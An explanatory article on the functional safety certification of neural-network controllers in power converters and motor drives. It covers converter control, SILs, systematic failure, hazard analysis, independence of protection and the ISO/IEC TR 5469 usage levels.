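# Functional safety certification of learned controllers in power converters

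## Power converters, learned controllers and safety integrity levels

A power converter is an electronic circuit that changes electrical power from one form to another. One kind turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Another turns the fixed voltage of a battery into the varying voltage and frequency that make a motor run at a chosen speed; that converter and its motor form a motor drive. Converters run lifts, pumps, machine tools, trains and electric cars, so a faulty one can start a machine while someone has a hand in it. A faulty solar converter can catch fire on a roof.

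Manufacturers therefore have independent bodies examine the parts of a converter that people's safety depends on. The bodies usually assess these parts against IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or a product standard based on it. These standards cover functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems working correctly.

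The standards were developed for circuits and programs that engineers design piece by piece. Researchers now also train neural networks to control converters. A neural network is a long arithmetical formula with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from data, so nobody writes the resulting control rule by hand. Whether an assessor can accept such a controller, and for which tasks, depends on how converters work and on what the standards require.

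### How a converter works

The simplest useful converter steps a direct voltage down. A transistor switch connects the input, say 48 V, to a coil for part of each cycle, and a second switch connects the coil to ground for the rest. The duty cycle is the fraction of each cycle during which the first switch conducts. The coil and a capacitor after it filter the chopped voltage, leaving little more than its average. A duty cycle of 0.25 therefore gives 0.25 × 48 V = 12 V.

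The output settles at 12 V because the rise and fall in the coil's current cancel over each cycle at that voltage. While the first switch conducts, the coil has 48 − 12 = 36 V across it and its current rises. For the rest of the cycle, it has 12 V across it in the opposite direction and its current falls. The two changes are equal in size because 36 × 0.25 = 12 × 0.75. With a coil of one millihenry and a cycle of 100 microseconds, each change is 0.9 A.

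A converter for a three-phase motor has three such pairs of switches, one for each phase. The controller raises and lowers the three duty cycles in turn to produce three alternating currents. The two switches in a pair must never conduct at the same time, because that would short-circuit the supply. The drive electronics therefore insert a brief pause between one switch opening and the other closing.

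Loads change, supply voltages drop and components warm up, so the duty cycle needs constant correction. Sensors measure voltages and currents, a microcontroller uses the measurements to compute a new duty cycle, and the switches apply it. A typical control loop does this about 10,000 times a second, which leaves about 100 microseconds to measure, compute and update. Faults develop on the same timescale. For example, if the output of the 48 V converter is short-circuited and its switch stays on, the current rises by almost 5 A every 100 microseconds.

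### Conventional control

Most converters use proportional-integral (PI) control. The controller takes the error *e*, the difference between the wanted and the measured value, and computes

*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫ *e* d*t*

where *u* is the correction to the duty cycle. The first term reacts to the present error, and the second keeps growing until a lasting error has gone. Drives often nest two such loops, an outer one for speed or voltage that sets the target of an inner one for current. The whole behaviour hangs on a few gains, and a century of linear control theory tells an engineer how close given gains come to instability. The weakness is that the gains suit one operating point better than others, and that the formula contains no limits: designers have to add current and voltage limits around it.

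Model predictive control (MPC) takes the limits into account when choosing switch actions. At every step, the controller uses a mathematical model of the converter to predict the effect of each candidate sequence of switch actions over the next few steps. It discards sequences that break a limit and picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of terms such as voltage error and number of switchings. It applies only the first action, then repeats the process with fresh measurements. MPC handles sudden load changes well because it can drive the current up to its limit without exceeding it.

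Looking further ahead takes much more computation. A three-phase converter with six switches has eight permitted switch combinations, so the controller must compare eight options to look one step ahead and 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences to look five steps ahead, all within 100 microseconds. Solvers can prune that search, but the computing time then varies with the situation. Engineers can also solve the problem in advance and store the answers as a table of regions, but the table grows quickly with the number of steps ahead and the number of measured quantities, and soon exceeds a microcontroller's memory.

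### Two ways to train a controller

In a learned controller, a neural network replaces the control law, the rule that computes the duty cycle from measurements. There are two main ways to obtain such a controller.

In imitation learning, engineers run a baseline controller, often an MPC with a long horizon, on a desktop computer, where it need not run in real time. They record its output *u\** for many thousands of situations *x*, then train the network to produce outputs π(*x*) close to *u\**, usually by minimising the average of (π(*x*) − *u\**)². The trained network approximates the baseline controller with less computation. A common problem is that a small error steers the converter into a state slightly off the recorded paths, where the network has had less training and may err more. To counter this, engineers run the partly trained network, compute the baseline controller's output for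 the states that result, and add those outputs to the training data.

In reinforcement learning, the network acts on a simulated converter, a formula called the reward scores the results, and training shifts the weights towards actions that score higher over time. The reward might subtract points for voltage error and for current above a limit. Training varies the actions at random to find better ones. Some of these actions could destroy transistors in a real converter, which is one reason to train in simulation. Because the network has no teacher to imitate, it can in principle outperform any baseline, but its performance depends on the simulator and the reward.

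A network with six measured inputs, two layers of 32 units and one output has 1,313 weights, which fill about five kilobytes. One evaluation takes about 1,250 multiplications. At four clock cycles per multiplication, a processor with a 100 MHz clock finishes in 50 microseconds, half of the available interval. This time does not depend on the prediction horizon of the MPC that the network imitates. Inexpensive hardware can therefore achieve the quick transient response of long-horizon MPC, to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

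Learning can also be used in a part of the controller where its errors affect the output less directly. Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, describe schemes in which an MPC still computes the action and only its model, or a correction to the model, comes from data. One scheme uses a simple linear model, based on physics, to guarantee that the limits hold, and a learned model to improve performance. A bad learned model then reduces performance but does not invalidate the guarantee. A network that replaces the whole control law has no such division, so any guarantee has to come from analysis of the network or from equipment around it.

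Engineers can let a network keep training in service, or they can freeze it by fixing its weights at release. Nearly everything that makes certification conceivable depends on freezing the network.

### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

IEC 61508 begins with the equipment and how it can harm people. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a rotating shaft, and a hazardous event is an occurrence that may lead to that harm. In the washing machine example in *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), the spinning drum is the hazard, and the hazardous event is someone opening the door while it spins. For a motor drive, the event might be an unexpected start during maintenance, and for a solar inverter, it might be current leaking to earth through a person.

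The system that runs the equipment in normal use is called the EUC control system in the standard, where EUC stands for "equipment under control". Its malfunctions can cause hazardous events. If the remaining risk is too high, the designers add a safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there to protect against a specific hazardous event. The best-known safety function in drives is safe torque off (STO), which stops torque-producing power from reaching the motor.

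A learned controller may serve as the ordinary control system, carry out a safety function, or have a role somewhere in between, and a technical report by ISO and IEC grades these roles by usage level. Designers cannot always treat the controller as ordinary control because, as Lundteigen points out, a control function is within the scope of functional safety if safety depends on it continuously during normal operation.

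Every safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which specifies how reliably it must work. The level applies to the function, not to a device or chip. For a function called on at most about once a year, reliability is measured by PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails dangerously when called on. For a function that is called on more often or acts continuously, it is measured by PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

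| SIL | PFDavg (rare demands) | Risk reduction (1/PFDavg) | PFH (frequent or continuous), per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |

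Lundteigen works through an example of a function with a PFDavg of 5 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 range. The function may fail once in 200 demands, so if the dangerous situation arises once a year, the hazardous event occurs once in 200 years on average. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, though railway signalling relies on it.

The right-hand column matters most for converters. A SIL 2 function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, or 114 years. A controller running at 10 kHz makes 36 million decisions an hour, or 3.6 × 10¹³ in a million hours. Most single wrong decisions do no harm, because the next one comes 100 microseconds later and the filter smooths out the error. Even so, 99.9 per cent accuracy on test data, which is respectable in much of machine learning, is almost no evidence that a controller meets the SIL 2 limit.

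### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 does not let a developer assign a network's SIL by measuring its failure rate and looking it up in the table, because the standard distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures.

A random hardware failure comes from the physical degradation of a part, such as a solder joint cracking or a capacitor drying out. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the definitions in full and warns that "random" does not carry its statistical meaning here: "It means that your kit breaks." Because many parts wear out by many mechanisms, failures occur at unpredictable times but at predictable rates. Engineers use these rates to calculate PFDavg or PFH.

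Every other failure of a safety-related system is systematic. It has a fixed cause in the specification, design, manufacture or procedures, and only changing that cause eliminates it. Replacing a failed part with an identical one leaves the fault in place. For example, a program that mishandles negative current will do so on every unit sold, each time the current goes negative.

IEC 61508 gives no failure rate for systematic faults because the events that trigger them are hard to predict. Someone who knew exactly how often each situation arises in service could assign a rate to a software fault, and arguments from long failure-free operation rely on this possibility. Designers rarely have that knowledge, so the standard instead prescribes techniques for specifying, designing, coding and checking, with stricter requirements at higher SILs. Lundteigen reproduces several of the standard's tables,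 and four of their rows show this pattern.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting each development step | mandatory, low | mandatory, low | mandatory, medium | mandatory, high |
| Modules of limited size with clear interfaces | highly recommended, low | highly recommended, low | highly recommended, medium | highly recommended, high |
| Formal (mathematical) specification and implementation | no recommendation | recommended, low | recommended, medium | recommended, high |
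| Static analysis of error-prone language features | no recommendation | no recommendation | highly recommended | highly recommended |

"Low", "medium" and "high" describe how effective the technique has to be. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique must explain why, but can replace a recommended one with another that is similarly effective. Through these techniques, the developer achieves a systematic capability for the element, which is a grade of confidence from SC 1 to SC 4. The grades match the four SILs, which specify what the function needs.

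A wrong output from a trained network is a systematic failure by this definition. Its cause lies in the weights, every copy of the product shares it, and only a change to the weights removes it. Ladkin also quotes a note that simulating the cause can induce a systematic failure, which is true here because the network produces the same wrong duty cycle whenever it receives the same measurements. The network's error rate on test data, however low, therefore does not go into the PFH calculation with the failure rates of the transistors. The assessor will ask which techniques prevented such errors, but the listed techniques assume that people wrote the design.

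Ordinary software once faced similar objections. Until the 1980s engineers built safety logic from relays, and Lundteigen recounts that they doubted programmable controllers because software was less transparent than wiring, its faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, and no accepted practice existed for developing it. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, supplied that practice. The precedent is only somewhat encouraging for learned controllers, because engineers answered the objections to software by making programs readable, modular and traceable to a specification, and training gives a set of weights none of these properties.

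### The standards for converters and drives

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. Voting on the first part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

Few converter makers work from the parent standard, IEC 61508, alone. The functional safety standard for industrial drives is IEC 61800-5-2. Its second edition, IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), applies the IEC 61508 framework to drives and excludes functions with rare demands, so PFH is the relevant measure. Its companion IEC 61800-5-1, in the third edition from IEC (2022), covers electric shock, heat, fire and stored energy in drives, and excludes traction and electric-vehicle drives.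 Solar inverters come under IEC 62109, a product safety standard whose general part dates from 2010 and whose inverter part dates from 2011. Traction inverters in electric cars come under ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), which replaces the SILs with four automotive levels, ASIL A to ASIL D.

### Deterministic, analysable, specified

Engineers often object to using neural networks in safety work, calling them "unpredictable". The word can refer to three different complaints, only two of which can apply to a frozen network.

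A controller is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. For a frozen network with one hidden layer the computation is

π(*x*) = *W*₂ · max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

where *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are tables of fixed numbers and max(0, ·) replaces negative values with zero. This is multiplication, addition and comparison. On a microcontroller that performs the operations in a fixed order, the same measurements give the same result down to the last bit, today and in ten years. A few conditions apply. Some reinforcement learning methods train a network that draws its action at random, and the designer must remove the draw before release. If the network carries a memory from one step to the next, the memory counts as part of the input. Parallel processors that add numbers in varying order can produce tiny differences. A designer can meet all of these conditions, and the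 number of operations is constant as well, which is more than one can say of an MPC with an iterative solver.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agrees that such models are often deterministic, but adds that their output can still look probabilistic. It looks that way because sensor noise, ageing capacitors and unfamiliar loads give the network untested inputs, and small differences between inputs sometimes cause large differences in output. Lundteigen lists performance that degrades over time among the obstacles to using AI in safety systems. With a frozen network, performance degrades because the converter changes while the control law stays the same, as also happens with a fixed-gain PI controller.

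A controller is analysable only if someone can bound its behaviour over all inputs in its operating region, including inputs that no one tested. The operating region is the declared range of voltages, currents, loads, temperatures and component values. A deterministic controller is not necessarily analysable. The hash functions that protect passwords, for example, are deterministic, but they are useful because the only practical way to find their output for a given input is to run them.

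Exhaustive testing cannot fill the gap. Six sensors read with 12-bit precision have 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible combinations of readings, and a rig trying 10,000 a second would need 15 billion years. A PI controller has just as many possible inputs, but a single linear formula covers them all, so a short calculation at the limits of the input range also bounds the output everywhere in between. The small network described earlier is also made of linear pieces, but its 64 hidden units can divide the input space into as many as a trillion of them, each with its own formula. Real networks use far fewer, and mathematical tools can bound many pieces at once, so checking a network of this size takes more calculation than checking a PI controller but is not a different kind of problem.

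According to the ISO/IEC report, learned controllers are difficult to certify because of their weights. The code that multiplies and adds can go through the same reviews as any other software. Existing standards also cover the parameters of a simple model when engineers set them by hand, as they do with the gains of a PI controller. Trained weights are often too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify, so the report says they need other approaches.

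The last property is that correct behaviour is written down. A proof that the duty cycle never exceeds 0.8 is of little use if no document specifies whether 0.8 is dangerous at low load. In machine learning, according to ISO/IEC, the choice of training data and the formula being minimised take the place of a specification, so an assessor has no individual requirements to trace through design and test. Better analysis tools do not solve this problem, because they can only check a network against requirements that people have supplied.

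Converters are better placed in this respect than cameras in cars. No one can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, whereas the laws of a circuit are known and many of its limits are already expressed as numbers, such as a maximum current, a voltage band or a time within which torque must fall to zero. According to the same report, a known scientific relationship between the quantities involved makes it easier to show that a model meets functional safety requirements. The rest of the control law, which is the exact duty cycle for each of those 5 × 10²¹ combinations of readings, is hard to write down.

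A network trained to imitate a baseline controller can be compared with that controller in every situation. An engineer can write the requirement "stay within two per cent of the baseline" and an assessor can check it, although this carries over any mistake in the baseline. A network trained by reinforcement learning has only its reward as a reference. If the reward penalises voltage error but omits switch temperature, training can produce a control law that holds the voltage very well but overheats the switches. That law violates no requirement unless someone has separately specified a temperature limit.

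## Deciding whether the learned controller carries a safety function

Engineers find missing limits, such as the temperature limit in that example, by analysing hazards, and IEC 61508 puts this step before any choice of technology. They list the hazardous events of the converter and its ordinary control system, then define a safety function against each one. In *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, Fowler (2022) recommends starting from the wording of the hazard and negating it. For a drive, this might give "no torque while the guard is open", and the requirement is the same whether a relay, a processor or a neural network enforces it.

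Next, the engineers decide which device performs each function. For a learned controller, they can usually decide by asking whether the function would still work if the network produced the worst possible duty cycles. If so, the network takes no part in the function. Otherwise, it is part of the safety function, even if the design documents describe it as ordinary control.

### Hazards in a motor drive and a solar inverter

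Unexpected movement is the main hazard of a drive. An alternating-current motor keeps turning only if the six switches open and close in a coordinated sequence, so a failed transistor cannot keep it running. At worst, two failed transistors jerk a permanent-magnet motor through part of a turn. The controller, however, produces the coordinated sequence in normal operation, and a wrong output can start the motor while a technician is reaching into the machine. Safe torque off (STO) prevents this by cutting the signals or the power to the circuits that operate the switches. The duty cycles the network computes after that have no effect, so the current loop is not part of the STO function.

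Other drive functions act while the motor turns, such as safely limited speed, which lets an operator set up a machine at low speed with the guard open. In the usual design, the ordinary controller limits the speed, and a separate circuit measures it and triggers STO if the speed exceeds the limit. The network is then outside the safety function. If a designer leaves out the separate circuit and relies on the speed loop, the loop is the safety function. Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* reproduces an IEC explanation that gives motor speed control in a machine tool as an example of a safety-related system built into other equipment.

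Overcurrent can start a fire. The current loop limits the current in normal running, but it is too slow to protect against a short circuit. A typical power transistor survives a short circuit for about ten microseconds, a tenth of one control cycle, so the circuit that drives the transistor has to detect the fault and turn the transistor off. Fuses limit the damage if the transistor has already failed. Overloads develop more slowly. A current 50 per cent above the rated value produces 2.25 times the heat in the motor's windings and can ruin the insulation within minutes. A temperature sensor wired to a trip circuit protects against overload without relying on the loop. If the designer omits the sensor to save money and relies on the controller's current limit instead, the loop carries part of the safety function.

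IEC 61508 does not apply to every converter failure. Its draft third edition excludes hazards that arise from the electronic equipment itself, such as electric shock. For drives, IEC 61800-5-1 covers shock and fire. A transistor that fails inside a closed metal cabinet may only cost money. The draft allows, but does not require, manufacturers to use the same methods to specify the protection of equipment.

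Overvoltage can damage the DC link, the bank of capacitors that holds the direct voltage from which the switches make alternating current. A braking motor works as a generator and charges these capacitors, which can burst above their rated voltage. A bank of one millifarad stores ½*CV*² = 180 J at 600 V and 320 J at 800 V. A motor returning 5 kW therefore raises the voltage from 600 V to 800 V in 140 ÷ 5,000 = 0.028 seconds, or 280 control cycles. Many drives turn the surplus energy into heat in a resistor, which a separate switch connects when the voltage passes a threshold. The controller also reduces the braking.

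If a simple comparator operates the braking resistor's switch, and the resistor can absorb the most power that the motor can return, this protection works without the trained controller. But if the designer chose a smaller resistor because the trained controller brakes gently in every simulation, the controller is part of the protection, perhaps without anyone having documented it. Turning off all the switches does not always protect the DC link, because a permanent-magnet motor spinning far above its rated speed keeps charging the link through the diodes beside the switches.

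A solar inverter connected directly to its panels can avoid most of the overvoltage hazard by design. Panels produce their highest voltage when cold and unloaded. If the installer connects few enough of them in series, even that voltage stays below the capacitors' rating, and no safety function has to act. IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition of IEC 61508-1, requires engineers to consider eliminating hazards like this and describes eliminating them at the source as being of primary importance.

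The last hazard, islanding, applies only to the inverter. It occurs when a utility disconnects a line for repair but a solar inverter keeps feeding it, so a worker may touch a wire that should be dead. The obvious protection is a relay that opens when the voltage or frequency leaves its normal band, but islanding can occur while both stay within that band. The power drawn by a resistive load varies with the square of the voltage. If the inverter supplies 80 per cent of the power that such loads on the disconnected line would normally draw, the voltage settles at √0.8, or 89 per cent, of normal, and a relay set to trip at 85 per cent stays closed.

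Many inverters therefore also nudge the frequency of their current up or down. A live grid holds the frequency steady despite the nudge, but on a dead line the frequency drifts until the relay trips. The nudge reaches the line through the current loop, so the loop takes part in this safety function even though the relay is a separate device. A network trained to keep the current as smooth as possible might learn to treat the nudge as a disturbance and cancel it. It would then perform well in every test on a live grid while disabling the protection. Of the four hazards, islanding is the most likely to give a learned current loop a safety function by accident.

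### Declaring the controller safety-related

When the control loop takes part in a safety function, the designer can either redesign the protection so that it no longer needs the loop or declare the controller safety-related. A safety-related controller must meet the IEC 61508 requirements for the SIL of the function it performs. A neural network therefore needs systematic capability as well as reliable hardware. Whether it can achieve that depends largely on its technology class, a rating of how far existing or additional methods can show that an AI element is safe.

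Declaring a safety function can also add work on functions unrelated to safety. If one system performs functions with different SILs, the IEC draft applies the requirements of the highest SIL to every part that the functions share, unless the manufacturer shows that their implementations are sufficiently independent. Programmers can put a safety function in its own module and protect its memory, but a network that both regulates the current and limits it for safety uses the same weights for both tasks. If the limit needs SIL 2, the manufacturer has to develop the whole network to SIL 2, including the parts that only improve efficiency.

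A network inside a safety function can also create new hazards. Fowler separates the loss of a safety function, where it fails to act, from its corruption, where it acts at the wrong time or in the wrong way. Loss removes some of the intended risk reduction, while corruption adds a new risk. For example, a learned current limiter that brakes the motor hard for no reason might throw the load off a conveyor, and the hazard analysis has to include that event.

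### Leaving it as an ordinary control system

Most designers will prefer to keep the network out of the safety functions. IEC 61508-1 permits this under conditions in clause 7.5, which apply when failures of the ordinary control system can place demands on the protection. The IEC draft of 1997 lists four:

- The manufacturer supports the dangerous failure rate claimed for the control system with data from operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database.
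- The claimed rate is not lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
- The engineers determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes of the control system and take them into account in the overall safety requirements.
- The control system is separate and independent from the safety-related systems and the other measures that reduce the risk.

A control system that does not meet all of these conditions becomes safety-related. The clause numbers are different in the 2010 edition, where Fowler reports that clause 7.5.2.5 contains the 10⁻⁵ threshold and clause 7.5.2.6 contains the conditions for an ordinary control system.

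The threshold limits how reliable a designer may assume an ordinary controller to be, rather than setting a minimum standard of reliability. The best a designer may assume is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The controller may do better in practice, but a designer who needs it to do better is relying on it for safety. If the designer claims a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, for example, the controller must meet the requirements for SIL 1. HSE, the British safety regulator, sets the same limit in its guidance for major-hazard sites, which lists the claim for a non-safety system as "not better than" 10⁻⁵ per hour.

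The 2010 wording that Fowler quotes refers to the dangerous failures of a single function of the control system. A conventional drive might have separate routines for speed, current and link voltage, and an engineer could estimate a dangerous failure rate for each. A network that handles all three can't be divided this way, because changing one weight can affect all of them. The cautious course is to make one claim for the whole network.

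That claim needs data, but little exists for a newly trained network, which has no operating record. Databases list failure rates for generic equipment, not for a particular set of weights. A conventional reliability analysis covers random hardware failures but not the network's wrong outputs, which are systematic. However, the conditions set no upper limit on the claimed rate, so a manufacturer can assume that the network fails often, or all the time, and design the protection for that. Assuming that it fails all the time requires no supporting data.

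Whether the protection is independent of the controller depends on the details of the circuit. Suppose the controller and the overcurrent trip share a current sensor, and a fault makes it read half the true value. The controller holds the reading at 20 A, so the true current rises to 40 A. The trip, set at 30 A, also reads 20 A and does not act. To count protective systems as independent of one another, the IEC draft requires that they use different methods and types of equipment, be physically separate, and share no parts, power supplies or test procedures whose failure or misuse could defeat them all at once. If a design doesn't meet every requirement, the manufacturer can still show by analysis that the systems are independent enough. The same requirements suit the boundary between a network and its protection. They would rule out a trip circuit that runs on the network's own processor,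 and would count against using a second network trained on the same simulated faults, because both networks may well be wrong in the same situations.

### Failure modes that no one can list

The condition on failure modes is the hardest for a network to meet. Engineers can write a short list of a PI controller's failure modes, each with known causes: output stuck high, output stuck low, sign reversed, output frozen, and loop unstable. A network can be wrong in a different way for each of its 5 × 10²¹ combinations of sensor readings, and no one can say in advance which combinations will produce a wrong output.

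This difficulty is older than machine learning. Brazendale (1995) described the failure modes of computer-based systems as "complex, very large in number, and not always predictable". The IEC draft also allows for failure modes that are discovered late. In its example, the first analysis of a safety-related valve lists "fails open" and "fails closed". When engineers later examine the detailed design of the control system, they find that the valve can also oscillate, which creates a new route to a hazardous event. The draft therefore requires a further analysis whenever a later decision changes the basis of the first one, as replacing a PI controller with a network does.

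Engineers can avoid listing every way the network can fail, because a fault inside it can affect the converter only through its outputs, which are a few duty cycles between 0 and 1. They can assume that the network may produce any output in that range at any moment and in any order, or produce it late or not at all. This assumption covers every failure mode of the weights, the code and the processor, foreseeable or not. The engineers then need to determine from the physics of the circuit how it behaves under the worst sequence of outputs.

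In the 48 V converter from the previous section, the order of the network's outputs affects how high the voltage can rise. With no load and no losses, the coil and capacitor behave like a weight on a spring. After a sudden change in duty cycle, the output voltage overshoots its new average by as much as it initially differed from it. If the duty cycle jumps from 0.25 to 1, the average moves from 12 V to 48 V and the voltage peaks at 48 + 36 = 84 V. An engineer who considered only a "stuck on" fault would take this as the worst case. But if the network switches to 0 at the peak, the voltage swings down to −84 V, and if it then switches back to 1, the voltage starts 132 V below its average and reaches 48 + 132 = 180 V. Losses reduce these figures in a real converter, but alternating outputs can still do more damage than any constant one.

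A comparator that opens both switches when the output passes 15 V interrupts all these sequences early, and its designer does not need to know which one the network produced. The designer only has to allow for the energy left in the coil at that moment, calculated from the largest current any sequence could have built up. For hazards like this one, the assumption makes the safety case simpler than a list of failure modes would.

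The assumption is less convenient where the danger lies in a pattern of outputs. A torque that alternates at the natural twisting frequency of a motor shaft can break the coupling even though every value is within the rating. A trip that checks values one at a time will miss this, so the designer has to filter the torque command, monitor vibration or fit a stronger shaft. The range of outputs also has to include everything else the network can influence, such as relays, messages to other equipment and trip thresholds. A network that can adjust the threshold of its own protection fails the condition of independence.

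A narrower assumption would need evidence. For example, assuming that the duty cycle never changes by more than 0.1 per step because it never did so in training is an assumption about the network's behaviour. If safety depends on it, the network is again part of the safety function. A limiter in separate hardware can enforce the same bound, but safety then depends on the limiter, which needs its own SIL.

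### Usage levels A1 to D

IEC 61508-1 has two categories, safety-related and ordinary. ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides uses of AI more finely, according to how closely each one relates to a safety function. Its scope expressly includes non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. India adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The converter designs in the right-hand column below illustrate the TR 5469 levels.

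| Usage level | Role of the AI | Converter design |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A network in a solar inverter detects that the line is dead and opens the relay |
| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A network estimates the wear of the relay's contacts and reports it to maintenance staff |
| B1 | Helps to develop the safety-related system; the resulting function can decide automatically | A learning program derives overcurrent trip thresholds, which the product stores as a fixed table |
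| B2 | Helps to develop the safety-related system; the function cannot decide automatically | A learning program sets the scale of a wear indicator in the protection circuit, which only staff act on |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned current controller sometimes drives the DC link up to its overvoltage trip |
| D | Is outside the safety function and, because of separation and control of its behaviour, has no effect on it | A network on a separate processor forecasts the day's solar output for a display |

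A frozen network still runs in the product, so it does not drop to level B, which covers AI that engineers use only during development. The trip table in the B1 row does belong at level B, because the product contains only numbers that an engineer can read and check one by one. Level A2 needs care because, as the report notes, the grading of a diagnostic function can change with its importance. For example, a wear estimate that decides when staff replace a relay may matter as much to safety as the relay's own circuit.

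Most learned controllers in converters belong at level C. The ISO/IEC report's example of this level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and a current controller does this to the overcurrent and overvoltage trips. The same network may have no effect on STO if only opening a guard triggers STO. Since the level depends on the safety function, a designer should grade the network against each function and keep the strictest result.

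In the report's classification table, a network may go on learning in service only at level D, where the existing functional safety standards are enough whatever the technology class. At level C, a network that those standards only partly cover needs an additional set of requirements, and for networks in the most difficult class the report identifies no adequate set. This is stricter than clause 7.5 of IEC 61508-1, which places no requirements on how engineers design an ordinary controller once the clause's four conditions hold. The report is guidance and does not override the standard, but an assessor who follows the report may ask how the manufacturer trained a controller that formally carries no safety function.

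### How the controller can raise the SIL of its protection

The effect of a level C controller appears in the demand rate calculation. According to Fowler, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-1 allows engineers to state a safety requirement as a tolerable rate for the hazardous event. For example, the tolerable rate for a DC link burst in a pump drive might be 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or once in about 2,300 years. An independent trip protects the link, and every demand that the trip misses leads to a burst.

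With a conventional controller, the manufacturer has data to support one demand per 100,000 hours, the best claim that an ordinary control system may make. Hazardous events then occur at the demand rate multiplied by the probability that the trip fails on demand. The trip therefore needs a PFDavg of

5 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻³

which is in the SIL 2 range.

Now a learned controller replaces the conventional one. It brakes the pump faster by using the full voltage range of the link, but about once a month it overshoots slightly and sets off the trip. Nothing else has changed, and the controller still carries no safety function. But because the trip now acts more than once a year, it is in high-demand mode, and its target is a PFH of no more than 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which falls within SIL 3.

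The measure changes because frequent demands leave too little time to find a fault. Suppose the trip develops dangerous faults at a rate λ and a technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so PFDavg is about λ × 8,760 ÷ 2. The SIL 2 trip meets its target PFDavg of 5 × 10⁻³ if λ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The technician nearly always finds the fault first when demands come every 11 years. If they come every month, the next demand nearly always comes before the test, and almost every fault leads to a hazardous event. The same circuit then allows about 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour, 20 times the tolerable rate.

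The SIL rises even before the mode changes:

| Interval between demands | Demands per hour | Mode | Requirement for the trip | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 10⁻⁵ | low demand | PFDavg 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| 2 years | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | low demand | PFDavg 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 1 month | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | high demand | PFH 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |

A controller that performs no safety function can still raise the SIL required of the protection around it. HSE says designers should have considered the failure rates and failure modes of ordinary control systems whose failures can raise the demand rate on a safety-related system. Learned controllers deserve particular attention because manufacturers often choose them to work close to a limit, where small errors cause trips.

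The low-demand rows do not apply to machinery. IEC 62061, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), specifies its general requirements for high-demand and continuous mode. The accompanying guidelines, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), leave out low-demand mode and do not count the basic control system as a risk reduction measure. A machine builder who follows them claims no risk reduction from the ordinary controller's low failure rate, so replacing that controller with a network loses none. The risk of losing the lower SIL arises mainly in process equipment, such as the pump drive.

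A designer can try to keep the trip at SIL 2 by giving up some performance, for example by training the network to stay 40 V further below the trip threshold. In this example, the extra margin must reduce demands on the trip to fewer than one in 20,000 hours (2.3 years), and the manufacturer needs data to show that it does. However well the network performs, the manufacturer cannot claim a rate lower than one demand in 11 years without making the controller safety-related. A newly trained network has no operating record to support a claim between 2.3 and 11 years, so its manufacturer should plan for a SIL 3 trip from the start.

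## Finding what the standards say about trained networks

A trained network used in a safety function must have systematic capability, and Part 3 of IEC 61508 contains the requirements for software. The standard defines software to include data as well as programs, so Part 3 covers both the network's weights and the code that uses them. The 2010 edition's tables of techniques have only one row on artificial intelligence.

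### The artificial intelligence row of 2010

Table A.2 of Part 3 lists techniques for designing software architecture. The row "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" has no recommendation for or against at SIL 1 and is graded "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

People often read this row as barring AI at SIL 2 and above. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, leaves out the words "fault correction" and summarizes the row as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and treats IEC 61508 as practically a ban on AI in many critical infrastructures. It argues that conservative standards have held back AI that could cut the emissions of coal-fired power stations.

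Even if the row does cover every kind of AI, "practically a ban" is too strong. Under the standard's definition, a developer may use a "not recommended" technique if they justify the choice during safety planning and the assessor agrees. That is still a serious obstacle, since few manufacturers want to begin an assessment by defending an exception.

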